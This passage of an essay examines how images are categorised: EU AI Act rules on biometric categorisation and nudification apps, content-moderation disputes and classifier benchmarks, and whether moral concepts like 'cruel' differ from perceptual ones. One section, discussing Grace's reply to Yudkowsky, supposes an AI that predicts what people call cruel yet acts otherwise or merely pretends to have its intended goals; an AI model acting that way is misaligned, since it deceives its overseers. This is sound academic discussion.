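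Where the law permits biometric categorisation by sensitive traits, it classes the system as high-risk, according to SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)*. An amendment postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have had transparency duties since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm VdA.

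The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. Auditors may need to know people's race to find out whether a system treats them unfairly. Prabhu and Birhane had the same difficulty with gender.

The ban on biometric categorisation covers only listed traits, which do not include gender, age or character. Other parts of Article 5 restrict social scoring and some predictions of crime. A program that rates job applicants as "reliable" from their faces infers no listed trait and arguably no emotion, so neither the categorisation ban nor the ban on inferring emotions clearly covers it. It would probably count as a high-risk hiring system, whose makers have until December 2027 to comply.

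## Automated moderation of nudity, violence and hateful symbols

Content filters mostly classify what a picture shows rather than what a person is like, but their categories are also contested. A platform that publishes millions of photographs needs a more explicit definition of indecency than a newspaper reader does, because many reviewers and at least one computer program must apply the same standard.

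### From a written policy to a decision

A platform usually begins by writing a policy. People label example pictures according to this policy, and engineers train a classifier on the examples. The classifier gives each new picture a score from 0 to 1, and the platform chooses thresholds. For instance, it might automatically remove a picture that scores above 0.95, send one that scores between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and publish the rest. Users can appeal against a removal. A few disputes on Facebook and Instagram also reach the Oversight Board, which Meta, their owner, set up to review its decisions independently.

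Policies replace words such as "indecent" with features that a reviewer can check. Instagram's rule on nudity depends largely on whether a female nipple is visible, and a rule on violence may depend on visible blood. People who disagree about decency can usually agree on whether these features are present.

A visible nipple is a poor sign that a picture is indecent, so a rule against nipples needs exceptions. Instagram has allowed them in pictures of breastfeeding, childbirth, protest and health matters such as breast cancer. Rules about blood need similar exceptions for news, surgery and art. These exceptions are harder to check than the rules themselves, because they often depend on why someone took or posted the picture.

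Newer systems put the policy into the prompt of a multimodal language model. The policy in *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) has nine categories, each with a list of what pictures should not show and a list of what they can show. An operator can change the policy by moving an item from one list to the other, for example to permit pictures of cannabis in a country where it is legal.

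### Five disputes and their effect on the rules

In 2016 Facebook removed "The Terror of War", a 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. It also deleted copies that the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten and Norway's prime minister had posted in protest. Facebook first said it was difficult to allow a photograph of a naked child in one case and not in others. After worldwide criticism it restored the picture because of its historical importance, and a month later it announced that it would allow more content that broke its rules if the content was newsworthy.

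Nobody disputed that the 1972 photograph of a child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam showed a naked girl. Facebook kept its definition of nudity and added a second test, which weighs the public interest against possible harm. No visible feature can replace this test. Editors at the Associated Press decided to distribute the photograph despite their own rules about nudity, before it had any historical importance.

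In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2020-004-IG-UA*. Automated systems removed the post, although the policy already had an exception for breast cancer awareness. Facebook restored it after the Board took up the case, and the Board overturned the removal.

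The software had presumably detected the nipples correctly, so a better nipple detector would only have raised its confidence. It had not taken into account the captions under the photographs, which explained the symptoms. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the Board's recommendations included improving the automated detection of images with text on them. This would give the software more evidence without changing the rule.

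The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) criticised the rule itself. A couple in the United States who identify as transgender and non-binary had posted two pictures of themselves bare-chested with their nipples covered. Meta removed both, but later accepted that the removals were enforcement errors, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (2024).

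Meta could have corrected that error without changing its policy. But the Board also found that the policy relied on "a binary view of gender", as The Advocate reported, and was unclear for intersex, transgender and non-binary people. Reviewers have to check for *female* nipples, so they must first decide whether the chest is female. A reviewer who knows that someone is non-binary may still not know whether to treat their nipples as female. The Board asked Meta for clear criteria. Meta could remove this doubt by allowing all nipples or banning all of them, but many people would object to either.

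A case at Google shows that human review may add little to automated flagging. In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genital area because a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to reopen the account. A spokesperson said that Google's reviewers had not noticed a rash or redness in the photographs.

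The best evidence of a medical purpose was in the father's messages to the doctor, but the reviewers were looking for it in the photographs. The police could establish that purpose because they looked at more than the pictures. Unlike Facebook in 2016, Google did not change its decision, although the case for an exception was arguably stronger. Google had reason to be strict, since abusers could also claim their pictures were medical.

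A program that recognised swastikas perfectly could still flag a temple door or a wedding invitation, because Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used the symbol as a sign of good fortune since long before the Nazi party existed. Tilt and direction don't reliably distinguish the Nazi version. It typically stands on one corner, but the Nazis used upright ones too, and Hindu swastikas usually turn in the same direction.

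When the Australian state of New South Wales banned the public display of Nazi symbols in 2022, its parliament specified that a swastika displayed in connection with Buddhism, Hinduism or Jainism is not a Nazi symbol. The same shape can therefore fall into different categories depending on how people use it. An exception for museums, by contrast, permits people to show a Nazi symbol without changing its category.

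### How well people and classifiers agree

For *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures. They used 158 keywords to search two large collections for pictures in 11 categories that OpenAI's content policy prohibited. Two of the researchers labelled each picture "safe", "unsafe" or "not applicable", and a third decided when they disagreed.

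Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47. Like the kappa for perceived race in the previous section, this corrects for chance. If each annotator used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final results (47%, 31% and 22% of pictures), chance agreement would be

0.47² + 0.31² + 0.22² ≈ 0.37

and two annotators would have given the same label to a share of about

0.37 + 0.47 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.67

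or two thirds of the pictures. Professional moderators with a detailed policy might agree more often, since these annotators had only a short definition of each category. Some of the disagreement was probably about whether a picture was clear enough to judge at all.

The researchers scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags):

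F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares GPT-4V, an early multimodal language model, with Q16, a smaller classifier built on CLIP.

| Category | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | not covered | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.839 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | 0.590 |
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.423 |

Both models did poorly on hate. GPT-4V flagged 42.5% of the safe pictures in that category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, while Q16 flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. Both missed 58 of the same hateful pictures, including some tattooed swastikas. These results fit the idea that recognizing hate depends more on context than recognizing nudity does, although the training data may also have contained fewer examples of hate.

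Several classifiers did worse on AI-generated pictures, many of which look like paintings. The filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion scored 0.833 on real sexual pictures and 0.727 on generated ones. To test whether style was the cause, Qu and colleagues turned photographs that three classifiers had flagged correctly into increasingly strong imitations of oil paintings. The classifiers flagged fewer of them as the painted style became stronger. Only 17 of the original photographs remained after the researchers removed versions whose content had changed, so the evidence is limited.

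Not all of these were necessarily mistakes. Qu and colleagues judged pictures by their content regardless of style, but acknowledge that whether unsafe content remains unsafe in a work of art is an open question. Under a policy with an exception for art, allowing a painted nude would be correct.

### When the policy changes

A model given a policy should change its answer when the policy changes. The wording of the prompt already affected results in 2024, when GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 if Qu and colleagues asked only whether a picture was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 if they included definitions.

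Helff and colleagues tested this ability more directly by taking pictures that broke their default policy, changing the policy to permit the relevant category, and checking whether the model now answered "safe". The larger LlavaGuard model was 90.8% accurate on their whole test set, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4o and 50.3% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. Each figure is the average of the accuracy on safe pictures and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. LlavaGuard had the advantage of being trained on pictures that the same team had labelled.

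The researchers then combined accuracy with the share of policy changes that a model handled correctly, using the same formula as F1. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.9 on this measure, which seems respectable for a model that had missed 99% of the unsafe pictures. But every policy change in the test turned an unsafe picture into a safe one, so a model that calls everything safe gets all of them right:

2 × 100 × 50.3 / (100 + 50.3) = 66.9

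A better test would make the policy stricter as well as more lenient. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 62 pairs of pictures that people had labelled under five policies. In each pair, an image editor had changed only the offending part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Every picture was allowed under the most permissive policy, while 59% were unsafe under the strictest, which prohibited even kissing.

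A model that the team trained with ordinary labelled examples under the permissive policy classified everything as safe under the other four policies as well. Training under the strictest policy raised the model's F1 on that policy from 70 to 84, but lowered its accuracy under the most permissive one from 47% to 41%. Extreme policies like these are unusual, so the results may exaggerate how badly a model would handle a typical change of policy. But QwenGuard, an existing model, also made a more ordinary mistake when it flagged a revolver in what looked like a museum display, although its policy allowed historical exhibits.

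Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, separated what a picture shows from what a policy says about it. Three models recorded attributes of each picture, such as exposed nudity or a medical setting, and the majority answer counted. A fixed rule then turned the attributes into a decision. Two simplified rules for nudity would be

family policy: block if the picture shows exposed nudity

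medical policy: block if the picture shows exposed nudity and the setting is not medical

A clinical photograph of a breast has both attributes, so the first rule blocks it and the second allows it, without anyone having to judge whether it is indecent.

All three models agreed on 97.5% of the attributes, many of which were presumably easy to rule out. Since each picture had about 53 attributes, the models still disagreed on more than one per picture on average.

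The test used 265 pictures, nearly all of which were allowed under some policies and blocked under others. The table's last column shows how often a model was right about the same picture both under a policy that blocked it and under one that allowed it.

| Who judged | Accuracy | Right under both policies |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | not reported |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
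| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |

A model that always blocks a given picture can be right half the time and still score zero in the last column. Llama Guard 4 came close to this, so it seems to have mostly ignored the policy. PolicyShiftGuard did best after training on pairs of policies that gave opposite answers for the same picture. Newer general-purpose models may do better than the ones in the table.

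People weren't perfect either, even though a fixed rule determined every answer. They may have misread some of the policies, since each prompt combined seven of them, or disagreed with the three models about what a picture showed. The 89% therefore doesn't measure how often people agree on what is harmful.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes another approach, a system that compares each new post with a library of earlier decisions and labels it by a vote among the most similar cases. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library instead of retraining the model or rewriting its prompt. A change of policy altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the paper's dataset.

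Precedents can help with words that are hard to define, such as "newsworthy". Facebook could have added the napalm photograph to a library of precedents. But the next picture of a wounded child might resemble both that photograph and others that Facebook had removed. The system would return whichever label received the most votes, and somebody would still have to decide whether the resemblance was relevant.

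### Nude pictures of people who never posed for them

"Nudification" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The person may never have undressed in front of a camera, and the body in the picture may not look like theirs. Even when all this is known, it can be unclear whether the result is an intimate picture of that person. Rules against sharing intimate photographs without consent were mostly written for real photographs.

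The 2015 law against "revenge porn" in England and Wales explicitly excluded pictures that were sexual only because somebody had altered them. Lawmakers had foreseen such fakes, but probably not how easy they would become to make. So this is partly a case of open texture and partly the result of an old decision that came to look wrong.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. The 46 women are about one in six of the Parliament's female members, but the count includes pages that only linked a member's name to an app and old search results that may have had no picture behind them. They found manipulated pictures of eight members, all women, still online. They argue that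 the existing EU rules failed because the rules applied only after the harm, relied on victims to report it and placed the strongest duties on large platforms, while most of the material was on small sites.

The European Union has added a ban to its AI Act. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. Companies may not market a system made for this purpose, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to people who use a system only if their purpose is to make such material.

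The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

The regulation counts a depiction as realistic if it presents the person's face, voice or body credibly, even if it does not match their actual appearance, so no one has to determine whose body the picture shows. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies don't count. Programs for trying on clothes remain legal if they expose no intimate parts, and brightening an existing nude photograph also remains legal.

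These definitions settle the typical cases but create new borderline ones. "Realistic" is vague, because an image generator can produce every stage between a photograph and a cartoon. The list of intimate parts includes "exposed female breasts", which could cause the same difficulty for non-binary people as Instagram's rule. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the guidelines may resolve some of these doubts.

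### Perception, missing facts and value judgements

Moderation is arguably an ordinary perceptual task in which someone decides beforehand what counts as a correct answer. ImageNet's annotators had to decide what "canoe" covered before they could label kayaks. A platform must likewise decide whether a bare breast breaks its rules, and then a classifier only has to recognise one. The opposing view is that a camera cannot detect harm or indecency because they are matters of value.

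Both views are right about parts of a decision, but the second confuses missing facts with value judgements. An image often does not show whether someone consented or why a father photographed his child, but these are still questions of fact.

| Part of the decision | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible features | Is there a nipple, or a hooked cross? | A clear picture |
| Facts outside the picture | Did the person consent? Did a doctor ask for the photograph? | Messages, records or the people involved |
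| Terms that require weighing | Is the picture newsworthy? Does it glorify violence? | A reviewer's judgement, guided by earlier decisions |
| The policy itself | Should the platform ban nipples? How many wrongful removals are acceptable? | The people responsible for the rules |

The first row fits the perceptual view, apart from vague cases such as a nipple under thin cloth. It probably covers most decisions, since most pictures have no feature that any policy mentions. Most disputed cases belong in the other rows. The software apparently identified the nudity correctly in the breast cancer post and the father's photographs, but it lacked context in both cases.

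Someone who holds the perceptual view could reply that a policy can turn cases in the third row into cases in the first. For example, it could define "newsworthy" as "published by at least three national newspapers", which a program can check. This would make decisions more consistent, but it would exclude a photograph of a massacre that only a local witness had posted. Moderators would then have to keep removing such photographs or add another exception, and they could not decide which to do by examining the pictures more closely.

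A language model can also apply the word "newsworthy" without any such definition, and its answers may often match reviewers' answers. Each answer then predicts how people would weigh the picture's value against the harm, which is useful when people largely agree. If they are divided about whether to publish a photograph of a dead child, the model's output can describe the disagreement or favor one side, and the platform remains responsible for the choice.

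## Whether moral concepts differ from perceptual ones in kind or in degree

A platform can define nudity by listing body parts, but its moderators must still judge whether a picture is newsworthy. Words such as "cruel" seem to need this judgement in every hard case, so they may work differently from "canoe" or "vehicle". Writers on AI risk became interested in comparing moral and perceptual concepts because of an argument about faces.

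### The argument from faces

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that human value is "fragile", meaning that an AI might pursue nearly everything people value and still produce a worthless future because it left out one component. If it left out our dislike of boredom, for example, it might repeat a single excellent moment for ever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But image generators that have learned from photographs almost never omit the nose. A child drawing a face from memory makes that kind of mistake, as does someone writing down human values from memory. Grace, who made a shorter version of the argument in 2019, expects a program trained on many examples to make much smaller errors. An AI that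 learned a person's values as well as programs have learned faces might carry them out better than that person does.

Grace also doubts that there is a single set of human values that an AI has to match exactly. People's values differ, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. An AI whose values fell within this range would arguably be no worse in charge than some other human. The argument therefore doesn't require every moral question to have only one right answer.

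One reply is that a generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI with a goal looks for whatever scores highest. A program that searches for the image a classifier scores highest as a face may find a pattern that nobody would take for one. Defenders of the analogy answer that nobody generates faces this way, and that the program can also penalise images for being unlike real photographs. The penalty works for faces because a good picture of a face is a fairly typical one, but an excellent future might be unlike anything in the training data. A similar problem occurs in monkeys, whose face-sensitive neurons fire strongly at some synthetic images that people don't find very face-like.

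Another reply is that a system can know a concept without caring about it. A swindler may understand what a victim values, and an AI could predict what people would call cruel and do it anyway. Grace partly accepts this, and expects the errors to be small only if developers avoid creating a system that merely pretends to have the intended goals. People are also much better at checking a face than at checking the long-term effects of a plan, so they would be slower to notice a plan that neglects one of their values than a face with no nose.

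These objections concern whether an AI would find the answer to a moral question and act on it, so they would apply even if every moral question had a definite answer. It is a separate question whether an answer exists in cases unlike any that people have judged before. Face generators give little evidence about this, because they succeed when their pictures resemble existing photographs and never have to classify something unprecedented as a face or not.

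### Hens that feel no pain

Suppose breeders produce hens that feel neither pain nor distress, and a farmer keeps them in cages too small to turn round in. An inspector's camera system, trained on farm photographs to detect cruelty, labels the cages cruel because they look like others that people called cruel. Is the label correct?

New tests might show that the hens do suffer, which would make this an ordinary case of cruelty. But suppose everyone accepts that they don't. One person may say that caging them isn't cruel, because cruelty needs a victim who suffers. Another may say that it is cruel to breed an animal that cannot mind how people treat it. Until now, animals in such cages have nearly always suffered, so people have had little reason to choose between these views. "Cruel" seems to have open texture, much as Waismann thought "cat" did.

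Ordinary vagueness can arise on the same farm. If the hens could suffer and the farmer enlarged their cages one square centimetre at a time, no single enlargement would seem to end the cruelty.

### Four tests for a difference of kind

We may be able to tell whether the case of the hens differs in kind from the earlier cases by asking four questions. Is there a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict? Would informed judges converge on an answer? Could people choose the concept's boundary by stipulation without losing anything that matters? Does applying the concept commit a speaker to act, or at least to accept that there is a reason to act?

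| Case | Independent fact? | Would informed judges converge? | Can people stipulate the line without loss? | Does the label commit a speaker to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs of one person | Yes | Yes, with enough evidence | No, because the stipulation could be false | No |
| Sidewinder or horned viper | Yes, the snake's ancestry | Yes | No, although biologists can choose how to define a species | No |
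| Laptop or notebook computer | Only about the machine, not about which name is right | Yes, on accepting either name | Yes | No |
| Toy gun | Yes about what it can do, no about the word | Mostly, once they agree on the task | Yes in a catalogue, but a bad rule at a school gate could do harm | Only if a rule says so |
| Indecent image | Yes about what it shows, disputed about indecency | Often not, especially across cultures | A platform can, but people may still object to its rule | Usually, because the word condemns |
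| Cruelty to hens that feel no pain | Disputed | Unknown | A law can, but people may say the law is wrong | Yes, at least to see something against it |

No single column separates the moral cases from the perceptual ones. The choice between "laptop" and "notebook" has no independent fact behind it either, and nobody can stipulate whose face is in a photograph. The hens have a more unusual combination of answers. A stipulation about a face fails because evidence could show it to be false. A stipulation about cruelty also seems able to fail, but people don't agree on what evidence would show this.

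The last column needs some qualification. Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings at least a little motivation. Others reply that a person could agree that an act is cruel and not care. Even so, someone who calls the cages cruel and sees nothing against them seems to have misunderstood the word, whereas someone can call an object a gun without having any attitude towards it. A classifier's label of "cruel", by contrast, commits nobody to anything until a person accepts it or a rule attaches a consequence to it.

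### The case for a difference of kind

When annotators disagree about a canoe, they can look for a missing fact or adopt a rule, and that ends the argument. A parliament could similarly define cruelty to animals as causing them pain or distress. Courts would then know what to do about the hens, but critics could still say that the law permits cruelty. It would be odd to object that ReImageNet's rule permits people to call notebooks laptops when they really aren't.

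The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar point about "good" in 1903. Whatever definition someone offers, such as "what people desire", one can still sensibly ask whether things that fit it are good. Moore concluded that the definition leaves something out. This doesn't quite follow, because people can also sensibly question a correct definition they don't fully understand, but Moore's question seems harder to dismiss than a similar question about laptops.

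Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons supported the same side in the early 1990s by adapting Putnam's story about a planet with a different liquid in its lakes. When people there call the liquid "water", they don't contradict anyone on Earth, because their word refers to something else. Horgan and Timmons imagined another planet, whose people use "wrong" to criticise and guide conduct, as people do here, but apply it by a different standard. One population might judge acts by their consequences and the other by duties. Many philosophers feel that the two populations would disagree about what is wrong, and not merely use the same word for different things. If so, a change in how people use "wrong" doesn't change what they are talking about as easily as a change in how they use "sidewinder" would.

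One objection is that stipulations about perceptual words can do harm. If a school defines "weapon" so as to exclude toys that fire gel pellets, a child may lose an eye to one. Some astronomers still think the 2006 definition of "planet" was a mistake.

A defender can answer that people criticise these definitions for their effects. The school's rule is bad because it lets a child get hurt, and a definition of "planet" may be bad because it groups worlds unhelpfully. Neither criticism depends on what a weapon or a planet really is. But a critic of a legal definition of cruelty has to appeal to a moral standard, and people who disagree about the hens will probably disagree about that standard too. They can't settle the matter by asking what the definition is for, because that raises the same question.

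This seems to be the best argument for a difference of kind, but it doesn't show that the question about the hens has a correct answer. People might criticise each other's definitions indefinitely without anyone being right.

### Hart's park and the case for a difference of degree

The opposing view is that moral and perceptual concepts both have clear cases and unsettled ones, and that perceptual concepts merely have fewer unsettled ones. People are about as sure that setting fire to a cat for fun is cruel as they are that a giraffe is a giraffe.

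H. L. A. Hart described this structure in law in 1958. A rule against vehicles in a park has a core of settled meaning, which includes cars, and a surrounding area of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why such rules leave some cases undecided. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are indefinite where they have not foreseen a case. A council that bans vehicles has decided that quiet matters more than letting people drive through the park, but it has not compared quiet with a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a child arrives with one, somebody has to weigh the two. Hart thought this choice makes the council's aim more definite and, incidentally, settles what "vehicle" means in the rule.

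An apparently perceptual word can therefore require a value judgement in a new case. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, argued that it may be unclear how a rule applies even in a word's core cases. Suppose veterans want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't clear that the rule against vehicles forbids it.

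Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Waismann but used it to write about something different. The original German phrase means "porosity of concepts". Thornton says the English translation lost the reference to concepts, which encouraged people to apply the idea to laws and rules as well. Fuller's truck supports this distinction, because it is clearly a vehicle but it is unclear whether the rule applies to it. The hens could be the reverse case, since an inspector might be certain that the cages should go but doubt whether "cruel" is the right word for what is wrong with them.

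It is hard to test whether perception has fewer contested cases. Separate teams disagreed about roughly 42% of the ImageNet images that at least two of them had reviewed, while two annotators in *UnsafeBench* would have disagreed about an estimated third of the pictures. This doesn't mean people find harm easier to recognise than household objects, because the ImageNet teams chose from 1,000 classes and the *UnsafeBench* annotators from three labels, and the two collections contain very different pictures. A fair comparison would need the same people, the same number of options and a comparable way of choosing cases.

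Even a fair comparison of how much people disagree might miss a difference between moral and perceptual concepts. Suppose one panel splits evenly over whether a stool is a chair, and another over whether a farmer is cruel. The first panel could settle the question by tossing a coin and lose nothing. If the second panel did the same, half its members would think it might have approved of cruelty. The panels are equally divided, so the amount of disagreement can't explain this difference.

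### The same drift for dots, threats and ethics

Psychologists have found that moral and perceptual judgements can change in similar ways. In the first study in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 Harvard students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, was blue. In one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. In the other, this share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 351st dots. As blue dots became rare, students in the second group started calling some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's answers hardly changed.

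The team then repeated the experiment with 60 computer-generated faces, ranging from unthreatening to very threatening, and with short research proposals that students approved or rejected as if they sat on an ethics board. One clearly unethical proposal was to have people lick frozen human faeces. In an ambiguous one, researchers would give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching.

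| Question | Students | Judgements each | Share of blue, threatening or unethical items, at the start and end | Difference in drift between the groups (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot blue? | 21 | 1,000 | 50% to 6% | 12.50 (8.85 to 16.09) |
| Is this person a threat? | 48 | 800 | 50% to 6% | 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53) |
| Should researchers be allowed to do this study? | 84 | 240 | 33.3% to 4.12% | 5.10 (3.09 to 7.10) |

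The shares are for the groups in which instances became rare. The last column comes from a statistical model of the answers, where 0 would mean that such a group changed in the same way as the stable group. The scales differ, so one can't conclude that the drift was larger for dots than for ethics. The drift was in the same direction in all three experiments. When threatening faces became rare, students called more of the neutral faces threats, and when unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

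Levari and colleagues ran four more experiments with dots. The drift still occurred when they told students that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked students to be consistent, and when the change was sudden. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students reduced the drift but did not remove it. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the doubtful ones blue.

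One explanation is that people judge a thing partly by its rank among others they have seen recently. Among ten dots, a purplish-blue one seems unremarkable if it is the sixth bluest, but the same dot may seem blue if it is the second bluest.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor) reviews later work that fits this explanation only in part. Levari (2022) found that the drift shrank or disappeared if the range of the rarer category widened at the same time, as the explanation predicts. But other researchers have found the drift in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which rank alone doesn't explain. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) reports on one of these studies, which found that seeing mostly thin bodies can change which women's bodies people consider normal. Social expectations may therefore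 affect the drift.

These later studies extend the original work more than they repeat it. One team ran all seven of the original experiments, using Harvard students. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a website for organising replications, nominates the 2018 paper for replication and seeks collaborators.

### Does a trained network drift too?

Albrecht and Spektor also tested a small neural network that reads its inputs in order and has a short memory. It learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category. They then gave it a set in which about 90% of the numbers came from the lower half. They report that it identified only 61% of the numbers in the rare category, which shows that it favoured the common one, whereas people do the opposite.

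The published figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the network's boundary didn't move. The labels near the middle were apparently random, with the probability of the upper label given by

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 × (x − 0.5)))

where x is the number. Averaged over the lower half, this gives the upper label to about 7% of the numbers, and over the upper half to about 93%. Among 900 low numbers and 100 high ones, about 62 + 93 = 155 would carry the upper label, close to the 161 in the paper. A classifier with its boundary fixed at 0.5 would find only the 93 high ones, or 60% of them. The network's 61% is almost exactly that.

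In either case the network did not drift as people do. This could matter for content filters. If violent pictures become rare on a platform, human moderators may begin to flag milder ones while a trained classifier keeps applying the old standard. The two would then disagree more often, even though the written policy had not changed. Retraining the classifier on the moderators' new labels would make their shifted standard the new ground truth.

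### Why shared psychology does not settle the matter

The habit of comparison behind the drift can also affect judgements that have a definite answer, which is a problem for anyone who cites the drift as evidence that moral and perceptual concepts differ only in degree. A porter who has been lifting heavy suitcases may guess that the next one weighs less than 20 kilograms, and weighing it can show that the guess is wrong. The influence of comparison on ethical judgements therefore can't show whether ethical questions also have a factual answer.

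Levari and colleagues state that there are no "objectively correct" answers to whether a dot is blue, a face is threatening or a proposal is acceptable, but they write that the drift in these judgments occurred "when it should not have". Both statements can be true if the fault is inconsistency. An ethics board that rejects in the afternoon what it approved in the morning treats researchers unfairly, even if neither standard is uniquely correct.

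The paper points out that consistency isn't always desirable. A shopper's idea of a ripe banana should change with the bananas on offer, but a police officer's idea of assault should not expand to include jaywalking when violent crime becomes rare. The two cases differ because people use the concepts for different purposes, which measurements of drift don't reveal.

One person could say that students who no longer see outrageous proposals become better at noticing smaller wrongs. Another could say that their judgement becomes distorted, and a third that neither their old standard nor their new one is correct. All three would expect the students to give the same responses.

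The preparation for the ethics experiment may seem to offer better evidence, because Levari and colleagues report that 356 raters were in very close agreement about which proposals were acceptable. They rely on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, which was 0.85 for the 15 proposals that every rater saw. But alpha rises with the number of ratings that it combines. If it combined k = 356 raters, the average correlation r between two of them would be

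r = 0.85 / (356 − 0.85 × 355) ≈ 0.02

which is almost no agreement. If it combined the 15 proposals instead, it would mostly show that people who were strict about one proposal tended to be strict about the others. The raters may well have agreed, since some of the proposals were extreme, but this figure doesn't establish it. The team also chose the proposals on which ratings varied least, so the experiment can't show how often people disagree about research ethics in general.

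### Can a machine learn the concern behind a word?

"Cruel" is a thick concept, one that both describes an act and evaluates it, whereas "wrong" mostly just evaluates. Philosophers disagree about whether the description can be separated from the evaluation. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn thought that it can. On such a view, "cruel" might describe an act as causing suffering out of pleasure or indifference, and also express condemnation. The descriptive part would have open boundaries much like those of "vehicle", and a network could learn it from examples, but the condemnation would not be something to recognise in a picture.

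John McDowell argued in 1981 that such a separation may be impossible. The acts people call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could pick out without at least understanding the concern behind the word. Someone who had only memorised past uses of the word would not know how to apply it to new cases. If McDowell is right, the inspector's camera system could match people's judgements about every ordinary farm and still have no good basis for its answer about the hens, because it relies on visual resemblance rather than concern for animals.

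Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to views of this kind in 2000. They argued that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then agree about many new ones, so some pattern must connect the examples, even if nobody can write it down. This supports Grace's position, since networks are good at finding patterns that nobody can write down, as they have done with faces.

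But a pattern in past uses may not determine the answer in the new case. "Causes suffering" and "disregards what is good for an animal" could fit nearly every earlier example of cruelty to animals and give opposite answers about the hens. Similarly, one example of an invented animal in the experiment by Ogata and colleagues was compatible with seven definitions, but there the researchers could announce which definitions were allowed. Someone who shares the concern for animals may find one answer about the hens more natural, but others who share it could disagree.

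### If ethics has hidden facts

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks. They say, for example, that slavery was wrong even in societies that accepted it. If they are right, everyone could be mistaken about whether the treatment of hens is cruel, just as everyone could be mistaken about whose face is in a photograph. Much of the apparent difference in kind between moral and perceptual concepts would then disappear.

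The answer would still be harder to check. Alain Vizcay Osorio could show that he was not at the bank, but no record shows whether it is wrong to cage hens that feel nothing. Realists usually compare the case with clearer ones and look for principles that fit them all. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people's different ways of life explain lasting moral disagreements better than a failure to perceive moral facts does. Realists reply that self-interest and ignorance of ordinary facts cause many of these disagreements, and that people have disagreed for centuries about scientific questions too. The hens are a difficult case for this reply because, in the example, everybody already knows the ordinary facts and the people arguing own no farms.

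Russ Shafer-Landau argued in 1995 that even a moral realist can accept that some moral questions have no determinate answer. Miriam Schoenfield went further in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), arguing that if a robust form of moral realism is true, moral vagueness lies in the world and not in language or people's ignorance.

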